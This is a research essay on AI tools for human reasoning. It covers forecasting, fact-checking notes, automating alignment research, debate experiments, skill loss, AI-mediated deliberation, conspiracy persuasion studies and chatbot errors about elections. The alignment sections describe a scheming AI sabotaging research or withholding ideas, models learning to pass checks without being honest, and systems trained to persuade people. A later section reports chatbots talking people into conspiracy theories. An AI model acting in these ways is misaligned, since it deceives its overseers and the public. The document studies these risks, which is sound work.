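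Finnveden and Forethought still give several reasons to start early. A tool needs a long record of being right before people have good reason to trust it. People may also find it easier to agree on a method before they know its results. Two political parties might both accept an AI forecaster as a judge of economic policies today, but once it predicts that one party's policy will fail, that party has a motive to reject it. And people who reason well are better at recognising good tools, so a small early advantage could grow. Forethought supports this point with historical examples, such as the Scientific Revolution and the way cults isolate their members. These examples show that good or bad reasoning can sustain itself, but not that a few early tools would decide which prevails.

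Training and teamwork measurably improved human forecasts in the tournaments of the 2010s, but Finnveden notes that this kind of forecasting has not caught on widely. He expects AI forecasting to be more widely adopted because people are used to measuring AI systems numerically. Overall, these arguments seem to favour work that money cannot speed up later, such as building track records, designing tests and collecting examples of good human judgement, over building apps that a better model could quickly reproduce.

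### Which proposals need people to think better

Evidence that people lose skills by relying on AI is a serious problem for some of these proposals and nearly irrelevant to others, depending on what they require. A proposal may require that people reason better after they stop using the tool (unaided reasoning), that they reason better only while using it (assisted reasoning), or only that the answers be trustworthy. Answers are trustworthy when the AI is right and people have good grounds for relying on it.

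| Proposal | What it mainly needs | What would happen if users lost skills |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises for habits of thought | Better unaided reasoning | It would have failed |
| Tools that teach new concepts | Better unaided reasoning | It would have failed |
| Personalised courses of study | Better unaided reasoning | It would have failed |
| Rhetoric highlighting | Better assisted reasoning | Readers could not tell fair flags from unfair ones |
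| Briefings before a decision | Better assisted reasoning | Readers might not notice what was missing |
| Coaching by questions | Better assisted reasoning | Users might accept the coach's view as their own |
| Warnings of mistakes | Better assisted reasoning | Users might obey bad warnings |
| Provenance tracing | Assisted reasoning to follow the trail, trustworthy answers to use the rating | Fewer people could check the trail |
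| Notes on any claim | Trustworthy answers | Raters might approve bad notes |
| Reliability tracking | Trustworthy answers | Little, if experts audit the ratings |
| Tests of AI honesty | Trustworthy answers | Little, if the testers keep their skills |
| Forecasts on demand | Trustworthy answers | Little for short-term forecasts, which events soon test |

Only three of the twelve proposals depend mainly on people thinking better by themselves. This matches what the funders ask for. The *Judging Criteria* for FLF's competition include whether an entry helps a thoughtful person reason better about the case at hand and does so better than existing AI research tools. They don't include whether that person would handle the next case better alone. Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*, which announces a weekend of building such tools, predicts that eventually "unassisted decision-making just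 won't be competitive anymore".

The experiments on missed practice apply directly to the three teaching proposals. A personalised course could raise people's scores while they use it but leave them worse off than if they had studied without it, as happened to the Turkish pupils who used the ordinary chatbot. To detect this, its developers would have to test people without the tool, preferably months later.

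When people reason with a tool, losing skill matters to the extent that they have to catch the tool's mistakes. Highlighting rhetoric could strengthen or weaken readers' ability to notice it themselves. After months of seeing loaded phrases underlined, a reader might spot them in a printed newspaper, or might have stopped looking and assume that any sentence that isn't underlined is sound. Churina and colleagues found that one session with an AI fact-checker made little difference to how well people judged new claims ten days later, but one session is a poor guide to months of use. Researchers could give the highlighter to a random half of a group of volunteers for three months, then ask everyone to find the misleading sentences in unmarked articles.

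Forethought lists the decay of critical reasoning as a risk but ranks it below misleading tools and misplaced trust. That order seems right for most of its proposals. Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changes in what people say in public. If politicians and companies know that an AI will expose false claims, they have less reason to make them, and even people who never look at the ratings will hear fewer lies. The public could also benefit from tools that only experts use. Forethought compares these to weather satellites, which give many people better forecasts although hardly anybody looks at the data directly.

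Someone still has to be able to tell whether the AI is right, and in Community Notes that job falls to ordinary readers. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, argue that people should keep deciding which notes to show even when AI writes many of them. This protects readers only if the raters think about what they are rating. If raters got used to approving any note that sounded well informed, a program trained on their ratings would learn to write notes that sound that way, whether or not they were true.

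## AI assistance in alignment research

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. People who use AI in this research have to judge code, experiments and long arguments, whereas someone rating an AI-written note has to judge only a sentence or two. A mistake in judging this work could lead a company to release a dangerous system.

They also have more and more to judge. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. AI took part in more than 90% of the research work, though Claude did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Anthropic screens every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than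 one billion actions screened that month.

The figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The 26% is a rough estimate because the company based it on ratings from its own models. It also covers all of Anthropic's research, most of which is not about safety. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power that went into AI research, and about 12% of the part used by AI itself.

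METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't easily narrow this range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as the most informative.

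*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to speed up by the square of that amount, or about 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because the easy ideas run out sooner, and calls the figure very uncertain. If it is roughly right, a researcher now has to judge in a day the amount of work that used to arrive over a week or two.

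For now, people mostly use AI to carry out work and make the judgments themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its systems can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set priorities and decide which results to pursue. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions, found that people typically decided what to do and Claude decided how to do it. But AI is getting better at choosing what to do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of the next step compared favorably with the human researcher's in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

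### Why it matters whether people can check the result

In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a well-known problem in quantum computing theory. Roughly, the theorem means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer needs on most inputs. The Quantum Insider reported that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that experts have since read and understood it.

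A proof in Lean is a kind of computer program. Each step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small piece of software checks that it does. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the correctness of another AI proof, about the equations of fluid flow. People still have to check that the Lean statement is the one they wanted to prove, but that usually takes much less time than following the proof.

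An earlier attempt to prove the same conjecture shows how unreliable a quick expert impression can be. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson welcomed a 19-page proof by the mathematicians Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein. He said it looked "very approachable and clear", though he had not yet studied it carefully. The proof turned out to be flawed, and the conjecture stayed open for another seven years.

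Suppose an AI argues to researchers that a new training method is safe. It reasons that developers will reward a model for honest answers to questions they can check, so the model will learn to be honest and will stay honest when nobody can check. This conclusion doesn't follow, because the model might instead learn to give whatever answer would pass a check. Both habits produce the same answers throughout training and different answers afterwards. Researchers can't use Lean to settle which habit the model will learn, because they would first have to define honesty and describe training mathematically, and people could reasonably dispute both. Experiments can help, for example by testing the model on questions it wrongly takes to be uncheckable. But they can't establish how a future model would behave if it were better at recognizing which questions can be checked.

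Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some work, they only check whether a number went up, such as a model's test score. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether the mathematics is right. In conceptual research, experiments and formal proofs don't help much, so people have to rely on thinking about the question. Carlsmith counts philosophy and predictions about the distant future as conceptual, and thinks humanity's record there is much weaker. Much alignment research is normal science, but some is conceptual.

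Readers disputed this division in the online discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. One had found two published figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemicals, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers. To resolve the conflict, someone has to suspect that one experiment didn't measure what it was meant to measure, which is a conceptual step in ordinary biology. Carlsmith replied that how people can test an idea is what matters, not what kind of thinking produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it made predictions that others could check.

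The same reader then raised a harder problem. A researcher can usually check an AI's claim that a paper overlooks something specific, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that developers face a similar problem when they ask an AI for a better model design, since they never learn which designs it failed to suggest. That seems right, but a company that misses a better design ends up with a slower model, whereas it may not discover a flaw in a safety argument until after it has released the model.

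### The case for handing over research

Carlsmith's main argument for automating alignment research is that if AI speeds up the work of making models more capable while safety work depends on a small number of slow humans, the humans will probably not finish in time. Working out how to build a very capable AI safely could take an enormous amount of labour.

The goal is an AI that can safely do every mental task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argues that building one is no harder than building a safe superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability), since a safe superintelligence could do the research too. If people could build a safe superintelligence on their own, they could also build this research AI, and would then have much faster help with the remaining work.

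Carlsmith would begin with research that experiments or formal methods can check. AI could do a huge amount of it, including work on how to tell whether a model behaves the same way on tasks people can't check as on tasks they can, what is going on inside it, and whether it is scheming (secretly working against the people using it). Researchers could then use the improved evaluation methods to automate conceptual work. People could review the work as it appeared and step in only when they found a problem, without having to approve every step.

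Carlsmith acknowledges several ways this plan could fail. Researchers may not find a way to evaluate conceptual work. A scheming AI could sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. Companies may not set aside enough time, money or computing power. Carlsmith still thinks the plan has "a real shot", and considers it unwise to count on the alternatives.

### The case for strengthening human judgement first

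Other researchers doubt that people are ready to evaluate the alignment research that AI would produce. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that AI agents could produce "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments" even if none of them were scheming. Alignment research includes many tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly. If an AI made honest mistakes on these tasks and people found its work convincing, a company could unknowingly release a dangerous model.

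Training could make this worse, because an AI rewarded for answers that people find helpful may learn to persuade people instead of helping them. Forethought adds that if AI systems also evaluate each other's work, small errors in the earliest systems might grow. Its examples of what could go wrong include mistreating conscious digital minds and giving control of the future to digital minds that are not conscious.

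Forethought credits this concern partly to Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk. Dai stresses metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical reasoning works and what makes it succeed. People can explain what makes a proof valid much better than they can explain what makes a philosophical argument good, so they don't know how to train an AI to produce good philosophical arguments. Dai expects AI to improve fastest where data and feedback are plentiful, as in mathematics and programming, and to lag in philosophy and long-term strategy. On this view, people need to get better at philosophical and strategic questions, or at least gain the time to do so, before they rely on AI to answer them.

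One commenter on Carlsmith's essay makes a related argument about feedback. Companies can ultimately judge progress in AI capabilities by revenue, and they can recover from a failed model and try again. Progress in alignment can ultimately be judged only by fallible humans, and some failures would be permanent. Capabilities research may therefore be inherently easier to automate. The commenter concludes that society needs laws or norms to slow capabilities research.

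Carlsmith largely agrees, including about the laws and norms. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how far experiments can take alignment research. Unlike some of the critics, Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI alignment researcher without any major conceptual advance that experiments can't test.

The evidence on training people suggests that waiting for human judgement to improve would not be easy. At Princeton, a semester of intensive argument mapping raised students' scores on a law school test by about two questions. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic now makes as much progress in one semester as it used to make in two. Training could still help the few people who review safety arguments, but it is unlikely to keep up with that progress unless developers slow down.

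### Debate and critique

AI might also help people judge the work of other AI. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models, including GPT-4 Turbo, argue for opposing answers to questions about a story. The debaters could quote from the story, but the people judging the debate could not read it. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the possible answers. Debate also raised the accuracy of weaker language models acting as judges from 48% to 76%.

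Some of that gain must come simply from hearing about the story. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters and a stricter comparison. Judges were right 74% of the time after hearing one expert argue for an answer that was wrong half the time, and 84% of the time after a debate, so adding an opponent raised accuracy by about 10 points.

An AI model can also look for faults without defending an answer of its own. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model based on GPT-4 to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported some that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer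 nonexistent ones.

These results are encouraging for questions with a definite answer in a text or program. A debater who lies about a story risks having the other debater quote the line that exposes the lie, but there is no such line for a claim about how a future model will behave. Carlsmith doubts that these techniques could help ordinary crowdworkers evaluate new work in string theory, and conceptual alignment research may be even harder to evaluate. The experiments also used models far weaker than today's, and stronger debaters might expose more errors or make the wrong side harder to reject. All three experiments measured how well people judged with help, so they don't show whether anyone became better at judging without it.

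### Whether researchers would lose the skill

Some critics of automation fear a "reasoning decay" in which researchers hand over more work to AI, get less practice, become worse at noticing errors and so have to hand over still more. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* points out that people already miss many errors in model outputs, and that a handover could seem to go well at first and make everyone complacent.

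There is little evidence that experts lose skills when they use AI. Programmers who learned a library with AI did worse on a quiz about it than those who learned it without AI, but most of them were junior and the library was new to them. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and found "both hope and concern" about how AI was changing their work, but did not test whether their skills had declined.

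The worry is better founded for people who are not yet experts. After two teams used AI to solve the same problem in quantum encryption, the cryptographer Anne Broadbent was concerned about graduate students, because she would normally assign them this kind of work. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports that another researcher, Prabhanjan Ananth, shares her concern. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, recalls working on a hard problem as a graduate student and says the most important lesson was "that I could solve hard problems that (some) people cared about". Supervisors could still assign problems that AI has already solved, but students wouldn't learn that lesson from them.

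Experts may also keep their skill by correcting AI. In September 2025, Aaronson described telling GPT-5 how he knew its answer was wrong, and repeating this until it produced something useful (quoted in Willison, 2025). This is good practice in finding errors, but it depends on the AI making errors that an expert can find. Fourteen months later, an AI system proved Aaronson's own conjecture in three days.

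Another reply is that expertise is more useful when people use AI, so they have a reason to maintain it. In Anthropic's analysis of coding sessions, Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. This shows that expertise is useful, but not that using AI preserves it. The people in those sessions probably acquired most of their knowledge before they had an AI that could do the work.

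*Even more on AI and math* observes that proofs provide understanding as well as certainty, and that there may not be enough people to absorb all the proofs AI can now produce. Mathematicians can tolerate a backlog of certified results that nobody has studied. Such a backlog would be more dangerous in alignment research, where people need to understand why a method worked on one model to guess whether it will work on the next.

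### Four kinds of task

How much work people should hand over to AI depends on whether they can easily check the output and whether they will need the skill later. These two questions divide tasks into four kinds.

| | People won't need the skill later | People will need the skill later |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to check** | Making a training program run faster | Finding the bug that ruined an experiment |
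| **Costly to check** | Translating a large archive for a one-off study | Judging an argument that a training method is safe |

Researchers should let AI speed up their training code, because they can time the code before and after and confirm that it still produces the same results. If they forget how to do this work themselves, they lose very little. This advice hardly depends on experiments with students, since the check works no matter who runs it.

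Rerunning an experiment quickly shows whether an AI has fixed a bug, but researchers who never look for bugs themselves may be unable to recognise one in AI-written code that no test covers. The experiments on calculators and AI tutors suggest looking for the bug before asking the AI, at least some of the time, although this extrapolates from schoolchildren and junior programmers to researchers. Senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not, so a laboratory might reasonably set stricter rules on AI use for trainees than for its most experienced staff.

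With the translated archive, nobody on the team may be able to read the originals, and learning the language for one study would be a waste. The team can reasonably defer to a tool if somebody has measured its accuracy on similar material. They could pay a translator to check 300 passages chosen at random. If none contained a serious error, the true rate would very probably be below about 1%. But that would still allow up to 1,000 serious errors in an archive of 100,000 passages, so the team should have any passage that its conclusions depend on checked separately. The same statistics apply to experts and crowdworkers. The error estimate may not hold for the whole archive if the sample leaves out the most difficult documents.

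The safety argument is the hardest case, because a wrong verdict could do great harm and people will have to judge more such arguments later. An AI's most useful contribution is probably specific objections, since a researcher can check an objection but can't check an assurance that there are none. A second AI could defend the argument against them. In the nutrition experiment, people learned when an AI explained the facts and left the decision to them. This is a reason to hide the AI's overall verdict until reviewers have written down their own. However, Trattner found no clear benefit from having people judge health claims before they saw the AI's verdict.

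All of this evidence comes from students, crowdworkers and other non-specialists answering questions with known answers, so applying it to experts judging a safety argument is a long extrapolation. Laboratories could test fairly cheaply whether the findings hold for experts. They could take arguments that their researchers already understand well, plant a serious flaw in half of them, and randomly assign reviewers to work alone, with an AI critic, or with two AIs debating. A few months later, all the reviewers would assess new arguments without AI. Until someone does this, a company has little basis for treating its reviewers' approval of an AI's safety argument as strong evidence that the model is safe.

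## AI assistance in government and public debate

Institutions can correct mistakes in ways that one person cannot. In the early 2000s, the American system for allocating donated kidneys considered how long patients had waited and how many more years they could expect to live. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and whether it ignored medical urgency. After public consultations, the system's administrators adopted a formula that weighs ten factors, and doctors and patient groups praised it. The process took 20 years, which Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) see as its only serious flaw when they describe the case in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

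The rules improved without anyone having to become a better reasoner, because people said what they knew and whoever drafted the next version had to deal with their objections. A government office can also keep records of what past projects cost, require every new estimate to start from those records, and have a second person check the result.

AI could improve an institution's decisions without changing any official's unaided reasoning. It could also make those decisions worse if it leads officials to make the same mistakes, because having a second person check the work would then add little.

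### Statements that a group can accept

Consultations are slow partly because somebody has to turn many opinions into a text that people with different views can accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that researchers at Google DeepMind trained to do this, which they named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in small groups each wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The system then counted the predicted rankings as votes.

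Suppose two people in a group of five want to lower the voting age now, two want to keep it at 18, and one wants a trial in local elections. If the other four rank the trial second, it beats each alternative head to head by three votes to two, although only one person puts it first. In the experiments, participants then criticised the winning statement, and the system used their criticisms to write new drafts. The whole process took about 15 minutes per question.

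The 5,734 participants rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that a little over 56% preferred the AI's statements, a modest margin given that 50% would mean no preference. The AI took seconds and the human mediators took minutes, so speed may be its main advantage. Groups were also less divided at the end than at the start, which did not happen when people only shared their opinions.

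The procedure changed what some people believed, or at least the positions they took. The groups had no public decisions to make, and the reported results don't show whether participants argued better afterwards. Agreement is weak evidence that a group is right, since a statement can win support by being vague. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes an objection from the critic Volpe that designing a system to produce consensus may conflict with real deliberation. Habermas himself did not think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus.

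A government that used such a system would also have to decide how much weight to give minority opinions. The machine's first statements represented majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them, but its revised statements gave minorities more weight than that, which might be a flaw or a merit. The government would have to defend whatever rule it chose, and should not leave the choice to a software company.

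Even with a fast mediator, participants still have to read, write and come back, so *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. But people who send a representative may never read the other side's reasons, which gives them less chance to change their minds. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to take part in AI-run deliberation, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

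### Notes that strangers approve

Community Notes, the system on X that displays notes only if people who usually disagree find them helpful, already uses AI on a large scale. X began letting programs propose notes in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work for X and built its own note-writing program, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes displayed each day has since risen by 86%, with AI's help. In June 2026, their program wrote 52% of the notes that raters approved for display.

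To save raters' time, X limits how many notes a program may submit based on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that raters approve minus the share they reject. A program with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. This limits the number of bad notes even if nobody gets better at fact-checking. Human writers average a hit rate of 1.4%, with 10.4% of their notes approved and 9.0% rejected.

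An independent test had more mixed results. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own program on X between November 2025 and January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. This was partly because programs were given a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the AI notes usually arrived later and got fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness (0.21, against 0.18). Raters on the left, centre and right all rated the AI notes more favourably on average, though the advantage was smallest on the right.

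Notes change people's decisions about what to share. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% after a note appeared. This result doesn't show whether readers become more careful with posts that have no note.

These comparisons also measure approval rather than accuracy. X designed its program to win approval by predicting which of its drafts raters will like, submitting the most promising and deleting notes that are doing badly. On 42% of the posts with an approved note, only AI had written notes, so raters had no human-written note to compare with the AI's.

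### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

A chatbot can respond to each person's reasons for a belief, whereas a corrective note is the same for every reader. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which presented evidence against it. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated. The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

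*Science* later warned readers about errors in the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses. The 20% reduction and the two-month effect both remained after the corrections, although only the first of the two experiments had a two-month follow-up. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

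Other experiments had similar results. *Just the facts* varied the conversation in eight ways, with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most of the variations. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that the method also worked on theories with a long history and deep ties to prejudice.

Participants' beliefs were still changed two months later, when they no longer had the AI in front of them, so the tool had a lasting effect. Their reasoning might also have changed, because they came to believe less in other conspiracy theories that they had not discussed. But they could have become more suspicious of conspiracy theories in general without getting any better at weighing evidence.

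### Talking people into them

Some of the same researchers then tested whether AI could do the opposite. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

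| AI model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the AI was about as persuasive when arguing for a theory as when arguing against it, except when it had instructions to be accurate. In the first experiment, people also thought the misleading chatbot made better arguments and gave them more new information, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. David Rand, who worked on both papers, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that chatbots persuade because they "come up with facts or factual claims" and explain them clearly. During a conversation, people can seldom tell whether those claims are true.

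Misleading conversations with the AI also raised belief in theories that people had not discussed. This makes it less likely that better reasoning explains why belief in undiscussed theories fell in the 2024 experiments.

Developers can make chatbots less likely to mislead people. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 alongside the last three models in the table. Even when told to argue for the theory, it usually argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. The instruction to be accurate also cut GPT-4o's power to mislead by more than half, but did not eliminate it. A chatbot can still leave out context or choose true facts that suggest a false conclusion, and a fact-checker who examined each sentence might find no errors.

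In the first three experiments, a second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting point. That is encouraging, but the correction came immediately, and the researchers told people that the AI had misled them. People outside an experiment might never learn that an AI had misled them.

People were also more cautious in public than in private. The share willing to post online in support of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it, but rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, after the AI argued for it. Even if AI can spread false beliefs as easily as true ones, people may repeat the false ones less readily.

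### When everyone asks the same assistant

Officials often have to predict events, and AI can help with that too. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people forecast the answers to six questions. One group could consult an assistant instructed to follow the methods of the best human forecasters. Another could consult an assistant instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

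Both assistants made people 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. Surprisingly, even the deliberately bad assistant helped this much, perhaps because people ignored its worst advice or found its facts useful even when its numbers were poor. One unusual question affected the results a lot. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%.

The assistants changed people's forecasts during use, but unlike the experiments with short probability lessons, this experiment did not test whether people had learned to forecast. It also used older models. In an earlier tournament, GPT-4 on its own had done worse than the typical forecast of a human crowd, so this experiment is a poor guide to how much a person adds to a current model.

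Averaging many people's forecasts usually gives a better answer than asking one person, because their errors partly cancel out. Schoenegger and colleagues expected the assistants to reduce this benefit by drawing people towards the same number, but found no consistent sign of it. In principle, though, such convergence can make a group less accurate. If five officials vote on yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If all five instead follow an assistant that is right 80% of the time, each improves by 10 points, but the majority's accuracy falls to 80% because all five votes are now the same.

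Real officials already share some mistakes and won't always follow the assistant, so the loss would probably be smaller. An assistant that was right 95% of the time would beat the original committee anyway. But accuracy on questions with a known answer is only part of policy work. An official who asks ten colleagues for ideas hopes one of them will think of something the others missed.

Some evidence suggests that AI makes this less likely. In an experiment that Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024, people wrote short stories, some of them with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas more highly, but those stories were also more similar to each other. The result may not apply to policy proposals, and officials who give an assistant different local information may get different ideas back. Still, a department that asks one assistant for every list of options could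 easily stop seeing unusual ones.

### Chatbots as a source on voting

Many people who use the same chatbot will also see the same errors. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reports a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools before the American midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. The error rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

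The results depended more on the chatbot than on the question, and Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors. When the researchers asked the voting questions in Spanish, 32% of the attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

The test did not measure how often voters would have been wrong without a chatbot, so it can't show whether chatbots left them worse informed overall. Chatbots can inform people in some settings. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments by Semra Sevi and colleagues in which nearly 2,900 young American voters with no party affiliation could use a chatbot built to explain the parties' positions. The researchers reported large effects on knowledge.

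The causes of the errors matter more for government. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the United States. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Errors often came from websites that also seemed to have used AI to produce their content. In those cases, checking the chatbot's answer against its source would not have revealed the error, because the source contained it too.

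AI companies have tried to supply better sources. OpenAI says in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT will show information from the organisation Democracy Works when people ask about voting. Schaul and Duncan found that such partnerships had not prevented significant errors.

### What officials need to do without AI

Public officials are often the last check on a fact or a decision, so they need to keep some of their skills however good an AI assistant is. For example, voters can look up a polling date on the election office's website, but the staff who run the site have to determine that date correctly from the law.

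Reviewing an assistant's work includes noticing what is missing. Suppose an assistant drafts a briefing for a health minister that accurately describes three ways to shorten hospital waiting lists but omits a fourth, which is the cheapest. Checking each sentence won't reveal the omission. A reviewer has to know the subject well enough to expect a fourth option, or have made their own list first.

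Officials also need to ask where a claim came from. Three reports that agree are strong evidence if their writers worked separately, but much weaker if all three relied on the same AI summary. An assistant can help trace the sources, but a person still has to suspect that the reports share one.

Finally, officials have to answer for their decisions. An official who refuses someone a licence owes the applicant the actual reason, and a court may ask for it. A chatbot can supply a plausible reason in seconds, but it may not be the one that decided the case. An official who only followed a recommendation may not know the actual reason, and will find it hard to judge whether new information should change the outcome.

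An institution needs enough people with these skills, though not every member of staff needs all of them. It also needs a rule that sends important decisions to those people while the decisions can still be changed.

Researchers have tested some safeguards an institution could use. In experiments on conspiracy theories, instructing an AI to be accurate and promptly correcting its false claims both reduced the harm, though only within a single session. X has tried a third safeguard, approval by people who usually disagree, on a much larger scale. A ministry could copy that rule by requiring departments with opposing interests, such as finance and health, to approve the factual part of a briefing. However, officials have more at stake than X's anonymous raters and might trade approvals as favours.

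The argument for keeping sources independent is mainly arithmetic, as in the example of the five voting officials. A department could collect written estimates and options from its staff before anyone consults the assistant, then compare them with the assistant's. Trattner found no clear benefit when people judged health claims before seeing an AI's verdict, but that experiment tested what individuals learned. A department would do it to preserve disagreements among its staff that would otherwise disappear.

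Periodic exercises without AI have only indirect support, from evidence that practice maintains skills and that airline pilots' rarely used skills decline. In a simple exercise, staff could work through an old case without the assistant, after a colleague had removed an important option from the file or added an unreliable source. This would give staff some practice and show managers whether anyone still notices such problems. None of the experiments on deliberation, notes or forecasting included such an exercise, so managers would have to guess how often to hold one.
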